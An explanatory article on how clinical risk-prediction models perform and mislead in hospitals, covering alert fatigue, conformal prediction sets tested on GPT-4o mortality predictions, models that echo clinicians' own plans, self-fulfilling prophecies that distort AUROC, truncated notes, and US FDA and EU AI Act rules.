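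At two Duke University hospitals, software sent nurses alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, a simple score calculated from vital signs. The software sent 175,357 alerts during the study, including more than 100 a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system did not detectably change the rate of death or transfer to intensive care.

COMPOSER, a neural network for predicting sepsis at the University of California, San Diego, sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses usually accepted them. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the alerts began. The study compared 145 days with the alerts to 705 days before them, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the fall.

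Even a correct alarm may not lead to any action. At Duke, case managers could offer help for only about a quarter of the discharges that a readmission model flagged, because they had too few staff and no clear action to take.

### Prediction sets and what they guarantee

When probabilities are unreliable, one option is to let the software output "uncertain". Conformal prediction, which gives COMPOSER part of its name, does this by producing a set of possible outcomes. A set with one outcome is a firm prediction, while a set with both "death" and "survival" means that neither can be ruled out.

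The method needs a calibration group of patients with known outcomes. For each of them, one calculates how badly the model did:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true outcome.

One then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a cut-off. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration patients, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. In general, with *n* patients and an allowed error rate α, it is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the cut-off, which might be 0.85.

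| Predicted risk of death | Score for death | Score for survival | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Death |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Death or survival |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Survival |

The guarantee is that the set will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time:

P(true outcome is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% coverage holds even for a poor model, which produces more sets with both outcomes. But it holds only if new patients and the calibration group are as if drawn at random from the same population. It is also an average over all patients, so coverage can be far below 90% for one group if it is above 90% for another.

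Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to GPT-4o in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*. They gave the model notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for MIMIC-III patients with acute kidney failure who had come through the emergency department. Of the 4,714 admissions, 19.3% ended in death. The team then removed most of the survivors so that deaths and survivals were equally common, and used half of the remaining 1,354 admissions for calibration and half for testing.

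GPT-4o predicted death for nearly every patient. It correctly identified 93% of those who died but only 13% of those who survived. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. The model was instructed to answer "yes" if the note suggested that the patient was "at risk of in-hospital death", and almost anyone in intensive care with kidney failure is at risk.

The prediction sets contained the true outcome for 90.4% of patients, which meets the guarantee. The figure was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors. No set was empty, so a full breakdown can be calculated from the published figures.

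| Prediction set | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Death only | 45.5% | 18.9% |
| Death or survival | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Survival only | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Two thirds of the sets contained both death and survival, so they were of no use to the doctor. The method almost never predicted survival alone. When it gave a single outcome for a patient who survived, that outcome was "death" about 94% of the time.

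The coverage guarantee would also fail on the original patients, of whom 19.3% died, compared with 50% in the balanced test. Coverage was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors, so with more survivors the average would drop to about 85% (0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1%). A firm prediction of death would be right about 37% of the time, compared with 71% in the balanced test.

A separate cut-off for each outcome would address this. One cut-off would come from calibration patients who died and the other from those who survived, so each group would have its own 90% guarantee. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this approach but note that it leaves fewer calibration patients for each cut-off. With a model as weak as this one, separate cut-offs would probably also put both outcomes in even more of the sets.

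### When the event is a clinician's decision

Clinicians decide whether a patient gets a breathing tube, dialysis or a vasopressor, and they often write down what they are considering. For example, a progress note might end, "Tiring. Anaesthetist aware, will intubate if no better by 6 p.m." A model with that note in its input can predict the tube correctly without having learned anything about failing lungs. The doctor wrote the note before the prediction time, so using it isn't leakage, but the prediction only repeats her plan.

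In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues measured how well a model can predict outcomes from clinicians' actions alone. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The input was basic facts about the patient and hospital, plus the items billed on the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two blood cultures or a dose of aspirin. It included no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared the networks' scores with published scores for models that had the full record.

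| Outcome | First-day charges (AUROC) | Full record (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

A model can therefore come close to a good score by looking over clinicians' shoulders, to borrow from the paper's title. The comparison is rough because the full-record models used different patients, from two hospitals. The charges also covered only the calendar day of admission, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. had only half an hour of charges.

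A model that has learned to associate a test order with death can mislead a doctor. Suppose she orders the test because she suspects a dangerous condition, and the result is normal. She stops worrying, but the model still predicts a high risk. She may then order more tests to look for something she missed, although the high prediction reflects only her own earlier suspicion.

The sepsis evaluation may show the same effect. Doctors often order a blood lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. However, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the mix of patients probably changed too. Keeping only predictions from before blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

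Signals from staff behaviour can still help patients. CONCERN, an early warning system, estimates risk from the way nurses document their patients, including how often they record observations. According to Amusa and colleagues, a randomised trial found 35.6% fewer deaths with the system. Such a system can be useful even when it detects only what a nurse already suspects, because the nurse's worry may not have reached the doctor who can act on it.

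Truncation makes the problem harder to see. Keeping only the latest notes preserves doctors' latest plans but discards older history, from which a model might learn something the doctor has forgotten. A high AUROC could then mean either that the model forecasts well or that it picks up what doctors already intend to do. Turtel and colleagues report only one score for all events, so their questions about vasopressors, dialysis and breathing tubes are open to this doubt.

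One could test whether the model relies only on treatment plans already in the notes by separating the test patients whose notes mention the treatment from those whose notes don't. If the model ranks patients well in the second group, where nobody has yet written "intubate", it has learned something about the illness. For the first group, a simple search for such words would be a useful baseline.

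### When a prediction changes the outcome

Test scores come from patients whose doctors did not have the prediction. Once doctors have it, they may treat patients differently, and the outcomes change. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can then cause harm and appear more accurate as a result.

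Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with a good chance of living six months. Its model predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The invented numbers below assume 100 patients with each type of tumour and no benefit from radiation for slow-growing tumours.

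| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of survival | 70% | 40% |
| Survivors if everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 40 |
| Survivors if only patients above 50% get it | 70 | 20 |

The new policy costs 20 lives. It withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and continues it for those who don't.

Before the policy, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which gives 9,900 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The survivor has the higher score in 70 × 60 = 4,200 pairs, and 4,500 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900 = 0.65. After the policy, 90 survive and 110 die, so there are again 9,900 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 70 × 80 = 5,600, and 3,700 are ties, so AUROC is (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900 = 0.75.

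A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model was working better than expected. Checking calibration would reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survive. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new data, the model would predict 20%, its calibration would look perfect, and the case for withholding treatment would seem stronger.

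*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with machines that take over the work of the lungs. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure, and the hospital's rule denies the machine to anyone below 10%. He dies without it, as do others like him. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

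They also describe the opposite case. A model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, and the blood pressure holds. In the data, the warning looks like a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital might switch off a system that was saving lives.

The meaning of a change in AUROC therefore depends on the setting. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possible cases for a simple setting, where the hospital treated either everyone or no one before it had the model, and the model divides patients into two groups.

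| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

An alert that prompts early treatment for sepsis belongs in the last row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is more a guide to what can happen than a test to apply.

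The same paper proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on its predictions, then either the treatments did not change or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Good calibration after adoption can therefore be a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatment.

Some predictions don't change a patient's outcome but do affect what doctors can learn from it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the patient dies, and no one can tell whether continued treatment would have saved her. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving such outcomes less weight when retraining a model, which requires a record of which predictions doctors received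 and whether they acted on them.

A cluster-randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps, and both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend one. Some wards or doctors get the predictions and others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Alternatively, a model can predict the outcome under each possible treatment instead of under past practice. This suits the radiotherapy case, where doctors need to know how much longer a patient would live with treatment than without it. It requires trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some past patients and not others.

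### Notes the doctor doesn't know are missing

A doctor who receives a prediction can usually read the whole chart, but the model may have had only part of it. For the invented woman with pneumonia, the latest 16,000 tokens include last night's fall in blood pressure but not the prednisone in her admission note. Suppose the model, given only those tokens, predicts a 30% chance that she will need a vasopressor.

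The patient's doctor knows about the prednisone. If the model's input included it, the doctor should leave the 30% estimate unchanged, and if not, she should raise it. She can't tell from the estimate alone whether it was included. She will underestimate the risk if she wrongly assumes that the model had the whole chart, and she may count the prednisone twice if she wrongly assumes that it had very little.

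A line next to the prediction stating what was left out would help, such as "This prediction uses notes from day 4 onwards. It leaves out 24,000 tokens of earlier notes, including the admission note." The software can generate this line automatically because it sets the cutoff.

Which patients lose the most text to truncation depends on the period the input covers. If it covers a lifetime, the sickest patients usually lose the most, because their records are the longest. But first-day notes can be longer for patients who survive. In the kidney failure study, they averaged 1,707 tokens for survivors and 1,321 for patients who died, perhaps because some died before staff had written much.

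In that study, errors were also related to note length. Survivors who GPT-4o wrongly predicted would die had notes about twice as long as those it classified correctly (1,812 tokens against 922). Patients whose deaths it failed to predict had short notes, averaging 461 tokens. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues examined some of the long notes and found many mentions of severe illness and emergency treatment but few clear signs of recovery. Shortening such a note could correct the prediction or make it worse, depending on which passages remain. Hospitals should therefore report results separately for patients whose records they truncated.

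Most evidence on how clinicians respond to predictions concerns whether they pay attention to them at all. In the reviewed studies of clinical alerts, staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in some systems. Amusa and colleagues report that staff trusted a model less when they could not tell how it worked or why it used a certain threshold, and that models performed worse when data were missing or delayed.

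A separate danger is that doctors trust the predictions too much. Telling them which notes the model didn't receive might reduce it. An experiment could give doctors the same charts and predictions, with and without a list of the omitted notes, and include cases in which leaving out a note makes the prediction wrong. Comparing how often doctors follow the wrong predictions with and without the list would show whether it helps. It might not, since staff who ignore most alerts may also ignore the list.

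### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
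- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results and discharge summaries.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued the current version of the guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing one from January 6. The January 6 version replaced guidance from 2022, and the law firm Cooley describes the changes as incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law.

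Several examples in the FDA's guidance concern risk scores. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for some scores that otherwise meet the criteria. The agency still oversees similar software for urgent decisions.

| Software | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Oversees it as a device |
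| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Oversees it as a device |

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A model that predicts a patient will need a breathing tube or vasopressor within hours would therefore probably count as a device. A readmission score that a doctor considers at discharge is more likely to fall outside the device rules.

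The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs the software needs and having its output point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A list of the notes that a token limit removed would fit this recommendation. Without that list, a clinician can hardly review the basis for a prediction, because she can't tell which notes the model used.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including data quality, information for users and human oversight. Most of these duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

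The new date depends on the kind of system. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, the date moves from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. For the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients, the duties start on December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS also states.

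One proposal during the negotiations would have taken medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The final text kept them in, alongside the existing device rules, and lets the European Commission limit requirements that overlap. Until August 2028, prediction software that counts as a medical device in the EU must meet the device rules but not the Act's high-risk duties.
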